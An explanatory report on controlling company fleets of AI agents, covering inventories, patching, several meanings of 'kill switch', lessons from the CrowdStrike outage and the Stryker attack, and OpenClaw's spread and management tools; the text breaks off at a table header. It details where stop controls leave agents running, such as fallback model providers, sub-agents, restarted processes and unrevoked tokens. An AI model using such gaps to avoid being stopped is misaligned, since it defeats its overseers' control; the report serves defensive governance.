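# Kill switches and central management for AI agents in companies

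## What AI agents are made of and what managing many of them involves

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that files expense claims for a business trip. The agent reads a photo of each receipt, picks out the vendor and the amount, and files the claim in the expense system. If the system flags the hotel bill, the agent may ask to look up the company's expense policy and then try again. Businesses also use agents to write code, answer customers and update records, and employees can install some of them without asking the IT department.

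An organisation's fleet is all the agents running in it or for it. Whoever manages the fleet has to know what is in it, keep it up to date and be able to stop any part of it. Companies do the same for laptops, but with agents it is harder to say exactly what to list, update or stop, because an agent has several parts, which often belong to different people.

### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network that produces text. It usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It keeps nothing between calls, so the caller must put any earlier information it needs back into the prompt. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, uses this to explain why a model alone is not an agent.

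The harness is the program around the model that runs its loop, holds its settings and executes its tool calls. In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task and the history so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use a tool, such as a search of a mailbox for one customer's messages. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the search, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps. Liu (2026) found such a limit in every harness reviewed in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University. The model never accesses the mailbox directly, which is why many of the controls on agents are outside the model.

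Writers define the harness differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", so its definition includes everything in the agent except the model. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) excludes both the model and the systems the agent works on, and acknowledges that the boundary is "not always sharp". Distinguishing the program from its contents helps with management, because someone can change an agent's instructions or credentials without changing the program.

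Instructions are plain text. They include a system prompt, which states the agent's role and limits, and often files in a project folder that the harness reads at the start of a run. Memory is whatever the agent stores for later runs. A skill is an add-on package of instructions or code that gives the agent a new ability. Liu considers editable files useful because a domain expert can revise an agent's working rules by editing one, but risky because an attacker who edits the same file changes how the agent behaves from then on.

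Agents use connectors to reach other systems. One common connector is the MCP server, which offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation. A company might run an MCP server with two tools, one that looks up a customer and one that changes the customer's record. The agent signs in to the MCP server, and the MCP server signs in separately to the database that holds the records. As of 2025, the protocol had not fully standardised the second sign-in, and developers often built their own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard.

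A program uses credentials to prove to another system that it is allowed access. The most basic kind is an API key, a secret string that often works until someone cancels it. Larger companies use an identity provider, a service that signs users and software in and issues their credentials. It gives the agent an access token, a short-lived credential that the agent presents with each request. It often also provides a refresh token, which lasts longer and which the agent uses to get new access tokens. An agent that runs overnight may still be working when its first access token expires, so it needs a way to get another.

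Some companies also send an agent's calls to models or tools through a gateway, a service that can refuse them. The gateway has no effect on calls that take another route.

An agent also needs a machine to run on, which may be a laptop, a company server or rented cloud computing. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated to it, and notes that a single configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. The number of agents a company has could therefore depend on which of these it counts.

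### Four kinds of deployment

Who controls which part depends mostly on where the agent runs. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore regulator traces a chain from model developers through platform, software and tool providers to the company that deploys the agent and the people who use it. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The usual division looks roughly like this:

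| Where the agent runs | Harness | Instructions, memory, skills | Credentials | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an employee's laptop | Vendor or open-source project supplies it, employee installs it | Employee | Employee's own logins and keys | Company, if it manages the laptop |
| Inside business software | Software vendor | Vendor, with some settings for the company | Vendor, within the access the company grants | Software vendor |
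| On a cloud platform | Platform provider | Company | Company, through an identity provider | Platform provider |
| In the company's own code | Company, often on top of an open-source library | Company | Company | Company or its cloud host |

In all four cases the model provider controls the model, unless the company runs a downloadable model on its own hardware.

The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can run on an employee's laptop. So can OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously in the background and takes requests through chat apps. These agents often use the employee's own files and logins, so other systems have trouble telling the agent from the employee. South describes logs in which an agent's requests look exactly like those of the person it works for.

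A vendor may add an agent to business software that a company already uses, such as a customer database. The company may have little more control over the agent than an on/off setting and some permissions. MSD, a drug maker with 75,000 employees, by default keeps these agents within their own vendor's product, according to a case study IMDA published. MSD reasons that a vendor tests an agent inside its own product and may not have tested it thoroughly across other companies' systems.

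On a cloud platform such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an employee describes the agent and picks its tools, and the platform runs it. Even then, the company's record of its agents can be incomplete. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that newer agents on its platforms get a dedicated agent identity in Entra, its identity provider, while some older ones exist there only as ordinary applications. An administrator who searches only for agent identities will miss those older agents.

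A company that writes its own agent has the most control over it, but must patch the code itself. PwC Singapore, for example, built a system of three agents that draft sections of internal reports. IMDA reports that the firm's in-house AI team monitors the underlying models for changes and handles updates instead of leaving them to users.

### Inventory, patching and stopping

An inventory is the full list of agents in use, with the owner, location, version, tools and credentials of each. Agents can start other agents, which complicates the list. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that operators cannot always see these sub-agents. The agencies recommend that companies record their agents in a trusted registry, regularly compare it with the agents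 actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it.

A registry can stop unreported agents only where systems check it and deny access to agents that aren't listed. Even then, an agent that runs on a laptop and uses an employee's login will probably pass as the employee.

Patching means replacing a faulty or vulnerable version with a sound one. An ordinary program usually needs one new version from one supplier. An agent can go wrong because of its harness, its model, a skill, an MCP server, an instruction file or its memory, and these may come from several suppliers. Updating the harness does not remove a malicious skill or a false "fact" that the agent has saved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore ask developers to keep earlier versions, so that operators can return an agent to known good behaviour.

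Vendors and administrators use the term "kill switch" for at least five ways of stopping an AI agent, and each leaves something running.

### Five actions that people call a kill switch

A hypothetical wholesaler runs a sales agent on a company server. The agent reads and sends mail from the sales mailbox with a token from the identity provider. It reaches the customer database through an MCP server, which holds its own database password. The agent has also started two sub-agents, a researcher and a mailer. The researcher runs inside the same process as the sales agent and looks up prospective customers on the web. The mailer runs on a different server with its own mailbox token and is emailing a list of 400 customers. A salesperson notices that the emails offer a discount that does not exist.

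The mildest response is to pause the run. The harness finishes the current step and waits, with the history intact, so that someone can correct the mistake and let the agent continue. The researcher also waits, since it shares the harness. The mailer keeps sending unless the developers built the pause to cover it. All the credentials stay valid, and anyone with access to the resume button can restart the agent.

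Ending the process is blunter. The operating system terminates the program, which also stops the researcher, but the mailer keeps running because it is a separate process on a separate machine. The sales agent's memory, including the phantom discount, remains on disk. The agent may restart within seconds, because many servers run a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes. It may also have stopped halfway through a change to the database. Liu warns that an interruption followed by a retry can silently corrupt records if the tool cannot safely repeat the step.

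An administrator could instead block the agent's access to its model, either at the provider or at a gateway. Without the model's answers, the agent can't choose its next step. If all three agents send their model calls through the same gateway, one block there stops those calls from every machine. But the agents' processes keep running and their credentials still work. If the mailer has already written its text and passed the 400 addresses to a simple mail-merge script, the script will finish the list because it doesn't need the model. The harness may also switch to a second provider when the first fails, which Liu lists among the ordinary design choices for a harness. Developers add this feature to keep agents working during outages, but it also bypasses the block unless calls to the second provider go through the gateway too.

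Revocation withdraws an agent's permission to use a system, usually by invalidating its credentials. The sales agent can no longer renew its access to the mailbox, though an access token it already holds may keep working until it expires. The agent's process keeps running and calling the model, and the company keeps paying for those calls. The research agent can also keep browsing the web, because that needs no credential from the identity provider.

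What happens to the mailer depends on how it got its token. In one arrangement, the sales agent asks a central server for a narrower token on the mailer's behalf. This adds a delay but lets the company revoke both tokens from one place. Some newer token formats let the holder make a narrower copy without contacting anyone, so the issuer may not know the copy exists. South finds "no clear, immediate mechanism" for passing a revocation down a chain of such copies to the sub-agents, and calls the problem largely unsolved. As one precaution, South suggests limiting how many times a credential works. A mailer whose credential allowed 50 messages would have stopped at 50, with 350 customers still to go, even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

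The most permanent action is to delete the agent's identity and everything it was entitled to, which South calls de-provisioning. South distinguishes this from revocation, which ends the agent's current access but can leave its identity registered and trusted by other systems. If an attacker had taken over that identity, it remains a "dormant but persistent threat". In South's account of de-provisioning, the identity provider deletes the agent's core identity, which invalidates its credentials, and then notifies every connected system. Those systems remove the agent from their access lists, and the company transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned.

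South would ideally handle the deletion through SCIM, the protocol companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts across many services. A standard way to describe agents in SCIM is still at the proposal stage. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft, proposes a format. It requires every agent's record to carry a flag that marks the agent as active or inactive, but each service decides what "inactive" means. Listing an owner is optional.

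In Microsoft's system, companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. Deleting the blueprint also deletes the identities made from it, though Microsoft cautions that this may take hours or days. Administrators can restore a deleted identity within 30 days. Microsoft advises companies to disable an identity while they investigate and to delete it only when they retire the agent for good.

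If the wholesaler deletes the sales agent's identity, the agent's process may keep running on the server, because the identity provider does not control that machine. If the mailer has its own identity from a different blueprint, the wholesaler has to delete that identity separately. The database password belongs to the MCP server and will keep working for the next agent that connects.

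## How companies manage laptops and ordinary software

When an employee loses a company laptop, an administrator can use one console to find it in a list, cut it off from company data and erase it remotely. This is part of endpoint management, the central administration of laptops, phones and servers and the software on them. Microsoft's product for it is Intune. Apple builds a management protocol into its phones and Macs, and Google lets companies set rules for the Chrome browser. Large companies manage thousands of machines this way, which makes endpoint management a useful comparison for the newer controls on AI agents. Its occasional serious failures are also relevant to agents.

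### Enrolling a laptop and controlling what runs on it

A company can register a new laptop's hardware ID before the employee opens the box. When the employee turns the laptop on and signs in with a work account, it enrols itself in Microsoft Intune and downloads the company's settings and apps. Apple offers something similar for devices bought through its business programme. Microsoft's *Learn about enrolling devices* explains that Intune recognises an enrolled device by a management certificate. Enrolment also creates a record of the device in Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, so a company can block unenrolled laptops from its mail, which gives employees a strong reason to enrol.

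Intune then fills in the inventory automatically. Microsoft says the data it collects includes the operating system version, hardware and installed apps, though some details may take eight hours to appear. The older report of discovered apps generally refreshes every seven days for each device, although Intune collects data on some Windows programs every 24 hours. A newer app inventory updates several times a day on active devices. Microsoft states that Intune never collects information on unmanaged apps on personal devices, so if an employee installs an agent on a personal laptop, it won't be in the report.

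Companies may be unable to keep a complete inventory even of their own machines and the software on them. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, call a "close-to-comprehensive" inventory the realistic goal. They say the old practice of scanning once a month or once a quarter is no longer enough, because machines and software change too quickly. They also want the inventory to list software libraries and record who administers each machine and how important it is to the business.

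To change a setting, such as a rule on disk encryption, an administrator picks it from a catalogue and assigns it to a group of devices. Each laptop fetches the change when it next checks in, and Windows enforces it.

Administrators can also set rules for which software may run. Windows can check a program's publisher or its digital fingerprint before letting it run. In Chrome, an administrator can block all extensions and list exceptions by extension ID, which stays the same from one version to the next. The administrator can also force an extension onto every managed browser, and users can't remove it. But these rules mostly control whether a program may run, and do much less to limit what it does afterwards. A company that allows the Python programming language on its laptops in effect also allows any agent written in Python.

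### Releasing patches in stages

Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but leaves less time to test whether the patch breaks anything. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend giving a routine patch to a small group first. For a large rollout, system administrators and security engineers might try it for a few days, followed by volunteers across the company for a few weeks. Everyone else then gets it if neither group has had serious trouble. Employees can postpone the installation during a grace period, after which the company forces it or blocks the unpatched machine from the network.

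In an emergency, the company can run the same stages much faster, with the first group testing the patch for a few minutes to a few hours. Before installing a patch, the company should check that it is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. Afterwards, the company should confirm that the patch took effect and is still installed, since a user might uninstall it or restore an old version from a backup. The company protects machines that can't take patches in other ways, such as isolating them from the rest of the network.

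Intune stages updates through update rings, which are groups of devices that receive updates on different schedules. A separate policy can keep devices on a chosen version of Windows, and another can deliver an urgent security fix without the usual delays. A company can also set a rollout to pause automatically when devices show signs of trouble, such as many rollbacks, according to Microsoft's *Windows updates API overview*.

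Microsoft's *Update rings for Windows 10 and later policy in Intune* warns that when an administrator manually pauses an update, a laptop receives the pause only when it next checks in, and may install the update before then. A laptop that was switched off can also install the update before receiving the pause when someone turns it on. The pause lasts up to 35 days unless an administrator extends it.

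Administrators can also roll back the latest update. Laptops start removing it as soon as they receive the order, and users can't delay any restart this requires. Administrators can roll back a major new version of Windows only within a period that the company sets, from 2 to 60 days, because the laptop then deletes the files needed for the rollback. Rolling back also pauses further updates of that type. When the pause ends, the laptop reinstalls the removed update if it still applies.

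### Isolating, locking and wiping a machine

If an attacker gets into a laptop, the security team may want to cut it off without losing the evidence on it. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint can disconnect the laptop from the network but keep its link to the Defender service, so the team can keep watching it. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, a company can also choose to leave Outlook and Teams working on newer versions of Windows.

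Intune has several more drastic commands. Remote lock, on Android, iOS and macOS, makes the owner enter the passcode again. "Retire" removes company data and settings but leaves personal files, which suits an employee's own phone. "Wipe" normally returns the device to its factory state. An administrator can send a wipe to up to 100 devices in one bulk action, and a pending wipe overrides less drastic commands waiting for the same device.

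All of these commands need a working connection, and Microsoft also requires the device to be enrolled. A thief can therefore block a wipe by keeping the laptop offline, but the administrator can see whether the device has carried out the command.

### How far the method carries over to agents

Intune sends the instructions, but the operating system carries them out, and an employee without administrator rights generally can't refuse them. Agents have no common layer that enforces instructions this way. Windows can block an agent's program on a laptop or end its process, because the agent runs there as an ordinary program. It can't do this to an agent inside a vendor's customer database or on a cloud platform. A company with agents in all three places would have to send its stop command through several vendors' systems, and each vendor decides what "stop" means.

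Settings are also weaker for agents than for laptops. If an administrator turns off a laptop's camera, the operating system keeps it off. An instruction that forbids an agent to email customers works only if the model follows it. To enforce the rule more reliably, the company has to put it in the harness or remove the agent's access to the mail system.

A managed laptop has its own certificate, separate from its user's account. To stop an agent that uses an employee's login, the company may have to disable that login, which also locks out the employee. Giving the agent its own identity avoids this, but only if the agent uses that identity for every system it accesses.

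Two laptops with the same build of an ordinary program have the same code, and an administrator can check the publisher's signature to confirm that nobody has altered it. An agent's harness version is less informative, because copies with the same version may still behave differently if their instructions, memory or model differ. A company can reduce this problem by fixing the model version and keeping old copies of the instructions, but it then has to track a version for every part of the agent.

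Wiping a laptop stops the programs running on it. But a job that an agent has started on another machine, like the wholesaler's mailer, keeps running, and access tokens already copied to that machine may still work.

Agents are easier to manage than laptops in a few ways. An agent on a cloud platform is usually online, so a command doesn't have to wait for someone to open a laptop, and the platform provider can patch the harness for every customer. Souppaya and Scarfone describe moving to vendor-run software as a way to share risk, since the vendor takes over the patching. The customer then depends on the vendor for the other controls too.

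| Function | On a managed laptop | Counterpart for an agent | What the counterpart can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Device certificate and central record | Registry entry and dedicated identity | An agent that uses an employee's login |
| Inventory | Device reports its hardware, system version and apps | List of agents with owner, version, tools and credentials | Short-lived sub-agents and agents on personal devices |
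| Settings | Operating system enforces them | Harness settings and platform permissions | Rules that exist only as written instructions to the model |
| Allowing and blocking | Rules by publisher, file or extension ID | Approved lists of agents, skills and MCP servers | Harmful use of an approved tool |
| Staged patching | Update rings | Staged release of the harness, model, skills and instructions | Changes to memory, or by a provider, outside any release |
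| Rollback | Removal of the latest update | Return to earlier versions of each part | Emails already sent and records already changed |
| Isolation | Network cut, with a link kept for the security team | Block at a gateway or firewall | Calls that take another route |
| Locking | Passcode required again | Paused run or disabled identity | Sub-agents, and access tokens that have not expired |
| Wiping | Return to factory state | Process ended, identity and memory deleted | Jobs and credentials on other machines |

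### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and block malware that loads early. However, a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program went to CrowdStrike's own computers first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent detection rules separately so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It did not release these rules in stages, and customers did not have the same control over them. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the rules as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

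CrowdStrike introduced the fault in February 2024 with sensor version 7.11, which could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition file for the new type of rule, which listed 21 input fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the rules that CrowdStrike tested and first released had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value.

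At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules in a file named Channel File 291. One of them required a specific match in field 21. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, picked up an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

Several checks could have caught this. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with the wildcard. The validator, a program that checks new rules before release, passed the bad rule because it was written as if the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule in March, using a sample, but did not repeat the test for each later rule. Four earlier rules had worked without trouble, which added to the company's confidence. The sensor also had no check to stop it reading beyond the end of the list.

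CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to companies that run critical services, and airlines were still recovering on Saturday.

Repairs took far longer than the withdrawal. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reports that someone had to start each computer in safe mode, a minimal form of Windows, and delete the file. Administrators couldn't rely on Intune to delete it remotely, because a computer that crashes during start-up may never receive the command. Disk encryption slowed the work further where staff had to find a recovery key for each machine. Microsoft assigned hundreds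 of engineers to help customers. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of its level the week before the outage.

CrowdStrike added the missing check to the sensor, corrected the number of inputs and began testing every new rule. It now releases each rule to a small group first and collects data on its effects before releasing it to a larger group. Customers can choose when and where they receive the rules.

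A staged rollout would probably have kept the damage small, though it would not have removed the bug. The crash came at the next relevant notification from Windows, so even a short trial on real computers would very likely have exposed the bug. NIST's guidance had recommended such trials two years earlier, even for emergency patches.

Microsoft also changed its rules to require partner security vendors to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It announced a preview of a way to run security products outside the kernel, where a fault should do less harm. A new feature, Quick Machine Recovery, lets a computer that can't start download a repair from Windows Update. Microsoft says the feature is off on business editions of Windows until an administrator enables it.

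CrowdStrike rolled out code updates in stages, but not data updates. An agent's instructions are also data, so a company could test each new harness carefully and still break every agent at once with a bad edit to a shared instruction file.

### An attack through the management console

CrowdStrike's outage was an accident, but attackers can also use central control to disable devices. On 11 March 2026 someone broke into the internal Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, and used Intune to wipe them. Stryker (2026) told customers in a letter five days later that the attack had disabled laptops, phones and virtual servers, and that the attacker had deployed no malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) later corrected this, reporting that investigators had found a malicious file that ran commands and hid the attacker's activity, though it could not spread by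 itself. The attacker had still used Intune, a legitimate management tool, to do the wiping.

The attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping, and some patients who needed personalised implants had their operations rescheduled. MassDevice reported that Stryker's manufacturing network was fully operational again by 9 April. Stryker's services on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working throughout because they were separate from the systems the attacker had reached. A company that put all its agents under one management plane could stop them faster, but it would lose some of that separation.

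A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged companies to give each administrator only the permissions needed for daily work and to use sign-in methods that resist phishing. It also advised them to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. Waiting for that approval could delay a kill switch, because the second administrator may be asleep while an agent is emailing false discounts to customers. As a compromise, a company could let one administrator pause a limited group of agents but require two people to delete identities or change the whole fleet's instructions.

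## OpenClaw: an agent that spread without central management

Stryker's administrators and the attacker could both manage the company's laptops and phones from one console. Companies whose employees installed OpenClaw in early 2026 had no such console for it. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published the open-source assistant as Clawdbot in November 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), he renamed it twice in three days in late January 2026, first to Moltbot because Anthropic thought the old name sounded too much like "Claude", and then to OpenClaw. In February he announced that he would join OpenAI and transfer the project to a foundation. By then OpenClaw had more stars (public bookmarks) than any other software project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

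### What OpenClaw can reach on a user's machine

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs in the background on the user's machine. Despite its name, it is part of the harness, not a checkpoint that the company runs. If a manager uses Telegram on her phone to ask the assistant for last month's sales figures, the Gateway on her office computer passes the message to a model. The model may return a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that searches her folders. The Gateway runs the command and sends the model's answer to her phone.

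A sandbox can confine such commands to a sealed-off part of the machine. According to OpenClaw's documentation, as of August 2026 the sandbox is off by default, and OpenClaw runs commands directly on the Gateway's machine without asking the user first. The default setup assumes "one trusted operator" and lets the agent use almost anything that person can, including files, logged-in browser sessions and the office network.

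Employees can install OpenClaw without administrator rights, and its traffic has no distinctive pattern that standard monitoring tools would flag, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*. The IT department may learn that OpenClaw is installed only when something goes wrong.

### The assistant for sale on BreachForums

On 22 February 2026, a user called "fluffyduck" on BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data, offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026) described the listing three days later. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, a security company that sells a way to block unapproved agents.

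The seller described the target as an automation company with 11 to 50 employees that builds assembly machines and installs industrial robots. The buyer would get the company's database and website, and a root shell, which gives full control of the computer. The offer also included the executive's OpenClaw assistant, with all its conversations and memory, its Telegram bot token and the API keys for Trading 212, an online broker. The executive had told the assistant about his wife, children and hobbies. According to the seller, he was still chatting to it when the listing went up.

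These claims all come from a seller who had joined the forum that month and had a reputation score of zero. Simonovich reports no independent test of the access.

How OpenClaw stored its data is better established. It kept conversation logs, preferences, contacts and API keys in unencrypted text files, which anyone with a root shell could open. Intruders often spend weeks searching a network for passwords and valuable data, but OpenClaw had already gathered much of this in one folder. Newer versions can keep keys in an outside password manager but still save the agent's memory as text files.

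VentureBeat later reported that when the security team discovered the breach, it had no built-in kill switch, no management console and no way to list the company's other OpenClaw installations. Simonovich doesn't mention a security team, and a company that small may not have one.

A kill switch would probably have done little about this break-in. The seller claimed to have a root shell, so stopping OpenClaw would have left the attacker in control of the computer. The company would also have had to cancel the bot token with Telegram and the trading keys with the broker, and it could not have recovered any conversations the attacker had already copied. The lack of an inventory may have mattered more, because the company couldn't tell whether other employees had installed the same assistant.

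### Why the exposure counts differ

Nobody has a reliable count of OpenClaw installations. Most published figures include only installations that anyone can reach over the internet. Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines, contact internet addresses in bulk and record which programs respond.

The highest figure with a date is almost 500,000 OpenClaw installations. Etay Maor, who leads threat intelligence at Cato, found them in a live Censys search during an interview with VentureBeat at RSAC 2026, a large security conference held in March. Maor said he had found about 6,300 in the software's first week and 230,000 the week before the interview.

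| Figure | Origin | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 45,000 | Shodan, cited by Simonovich | February 2026 | Installations that answer on the public internet |
| Almost 500,000 | Censys, cited by VentureBeat | 24 March 2026 | The same, as found by a different scanner |
| More than 30,000 | Bitsight, a security ratings company, cited by both | By late February 2026 | Exposed installations seen over a scanning period, or compromised ones (accounts differ) |
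| 15,200 | SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, cited by both | By late February 2026 | Installations that an attacker could take over through a known flaw |
| More than a million | Unnamed researchers, cited by TechTarget | Not given | Exposed installations, of which over 100,000 are open to takeover |

These scans can overcount or undercount installations. A machine that answers at several addresses may appear more than once, and some of the "installations" may be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A laptop behind an office firewall usually won't appear at all. OpenClaw's Gateway now accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so an ordinary installation should be missing from all these figures. The count on Censys could have doubled suddenly because OpenClaw was spreading rapidly or because Censys had become better at recognising it.

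Simonovich lists Bitsight's 30,000 installations as actively compromised, which would mean attackers had already broken into them. VentureBeat lists the same number as exposed installations with security risks. VentureBeat's reading is more plausible, since an outside scan can detect exposure much more easily than a break-in.

None of these figures separates company machines from hobbyists'. A company can scan its own internet addresses, but the scan will find only the installations that outsiders can also reach.

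### Known flaws and manual updates

Researchers disclosed three serious flaws in OpenClaw in early 2026. Each has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10.

CVE-2026-25253, scored 8.8, let a malicious web page steal the token that signs a user in to the Gateway. The attacker could then connect to the Gateway, escape from its container (a sealed-off environment for running a program) and run commands on the computer itself. Because the attack starts in the user's browser, it may also have worked on machines that internet scans could not detect. CVE-2026-24763, also scored 8.8, let a signed-in user break out of the sandbox by tampering with the list of folders where the system looks for programs. CVE-2026-25157, scored 7.7, let an attacker hide commands in the address of a remote machine that OpenClaw connects to.

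OpenClaw's developers had fixed all three by the time of VentureBeat's report from RSAC. But administrators had to update each installation by hand, and most had not done so, according to VentureBeat, which gave no figure. SecurityScorecard counted 15,200 reachable installations that were vulnerable, equal to about a third of Shodan's count, though the two scans may have covered different machines.

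Users also had to keep up with frequent new versions. OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026 lists the automatic updater as off by default, so users had to turn it on in a settings file or run an update command. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 106 releases in 230 days, most within a day or two of the previous one. If a company had tried each version on a small group for a few days, as Souppaya and Scarfone recommend, the next version would often have come out before the trial ended.

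The updater was still off by default in September, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*. Once enabled on the standard release channel, it waits for running work to finish, counts down for one minute and installs the new version. After 15 minutes it goes ahead even if the agent is still working. An administrator of that installation can postpone the update once, for an hour. But a single setting on the machine turns off all update checks, and a Gateway started by hand in a terminal only shows a reminder. An employee can therefore stay on an old version of OpenClaw indefinitely. With Windows, a company can prevent this through Intune.

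Malicious skills were another risk, and updating OpenClaw does not remove them. The security company Koi found 341 in its first audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and linked 335 of them to one campaign, ClawHavoc. VentureBeat reports that the total had reached 824 by mid-February. ClawHub now scans skills before installation, and users can check installed skills with a separate command.

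### What security vendors showed at RSAC 2026

Cisco introduced DefenseClaw, a free set of tools that scans an agent's skills and MCP servers. It works inside OpenShell, a program from the chip maker NVIDIA that isolates agents and limits what they can reach. Another Cisco product, Duo Agentic Identity, gives each agent its own identity with permissions that expire. Palo Alto Networks built Prisma AIRS 3.0 around a registry where companies must record every agent before the agent may operate. The product also checks credentials and controls traffic to MCP servers.

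These controls suit installations that a company has approved, because someone has to put the agent inside OpenShell, give it an identity or enter it in the registry. An employee who downloads OpenClaw privately does none of this.

Vendors offered ways to find and block unapproved installations. Cisco's Identity Intelligence and Cato's network service look for signs of unapproved agents in a company's traffic, but TechTarget warned that there is no distinctive pattern to look for, which suggests that they will miss some. VentureBeat advised companies to search laptops for OpenClaw's folder, use endpoint management to prevent new installations, and replace every credential on machines where the agent had run. Developers can also install OpenClaw through npm, a standard tool for JavaScript packages, so a company that allows npm has to look for this particular package.

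Staff at Kilo, which sells hosted OpenClaw agents, told VentureBeat about developers at government contractors who ran OpenClaw on servers they had rented themselves. The head of AI at one contractor reportedly said, "We can't see any of it." Endpoint management can't cover these servers because the company never enrolled them.

VentureBeat concluded that none of the RSAC products was a native kill switch for unapproved installations. A company could use endpoint management on its own laptops, but it had no single command to stop OpenClaw wherever it was running.

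### Central controls in late 2026

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 with a browser console for agents, skills, MCP servers and approvals. Users with limited access can ask for administrator rights, which an administrator must approve. The release addresses many of the earlier security concerns, "but not necessarily by default", according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*.

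Each console covers one Gateway. A Gateway is meant for people who already trust one another, and OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways for groups that don't. If 300 employees have each installed their own Gateway, the company has 300 consoles. The `openclaw fleet` command can set up isolated copies for separate groups, but it is still experimental.

OpenClaw also has a tool that checks settings against a company's rules, such as a ban on Telegram. The tool reports violations but doesn't block tool calls while the agent runs, according to OpenClaw's *Policy*. OpenClaw says another console, Crabhelm, can send settings to several agents at once. It changes model settings, chat access and logging, but not credentials or memory. If a change fails on some agents, the others keep it, so the agents may end up with different settings. It is unclear whether Crabhelm is generally available.

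The most ambitious project is OpenClaw Enterprise, a management plane that began at OpenAI and now belongs to the OpenClaw Foundation. Lin announced it on 29 September in *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), acknowledging that most IT departments ban such agents by default. A company installs it on its own servers and runs its agents there, with a separate area for each team. The software keeps a permanent log of every tool call, according to Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026). At launch, the Foundation recommended it only for internal pilots and planned version 1.0 for the end of the year. Lin's announcement doesn't mention forced updates or remote disabling, though a company can replace or stop software on its own servers without a special feature.

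Several other organisations have built central controls around OpenClaw. Since April, Kilo has sold KiloClaw for Organizations, which runs the agents on Kilo's systems and lets a company use its existing sign-in service. VentureBeat reports that administrators can limit models, permissions and session lengths. Kilo also suggests giving every employee a second, read-only "bot account" for the agent. DaoCloud's ClawOS lets administrators create and delete the OpenClaw agents it hosts. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes the university's own console, which can suspend users.

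Two products extend central control to an employee's own machine. In Tencent Cloud's *An OpenClaw's Enterprise Journey*, an administrator issues a ten-minute token, which the employee uses to enrol a local OpenClaw. ClawForge, an open-source project, connects each machine to a company server through a plugin. The makers' announcement, reposted on HN Showcase, lists skill approval, activity logs and an emergency kill switch. The plugin applies the company's rules locally and "fails secure" if it can't reach the server, so an employee can't escape the rules just by disconnecting. However, a server outage could disrupt every enrolled agent, and someone with full control of the machine might be able to remove the plugin. ClawForge's *Quick start* names OpenClaw and Claude Code as the first agents it covers.

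| Product | Console | Updates | Remote stop | Coverage |
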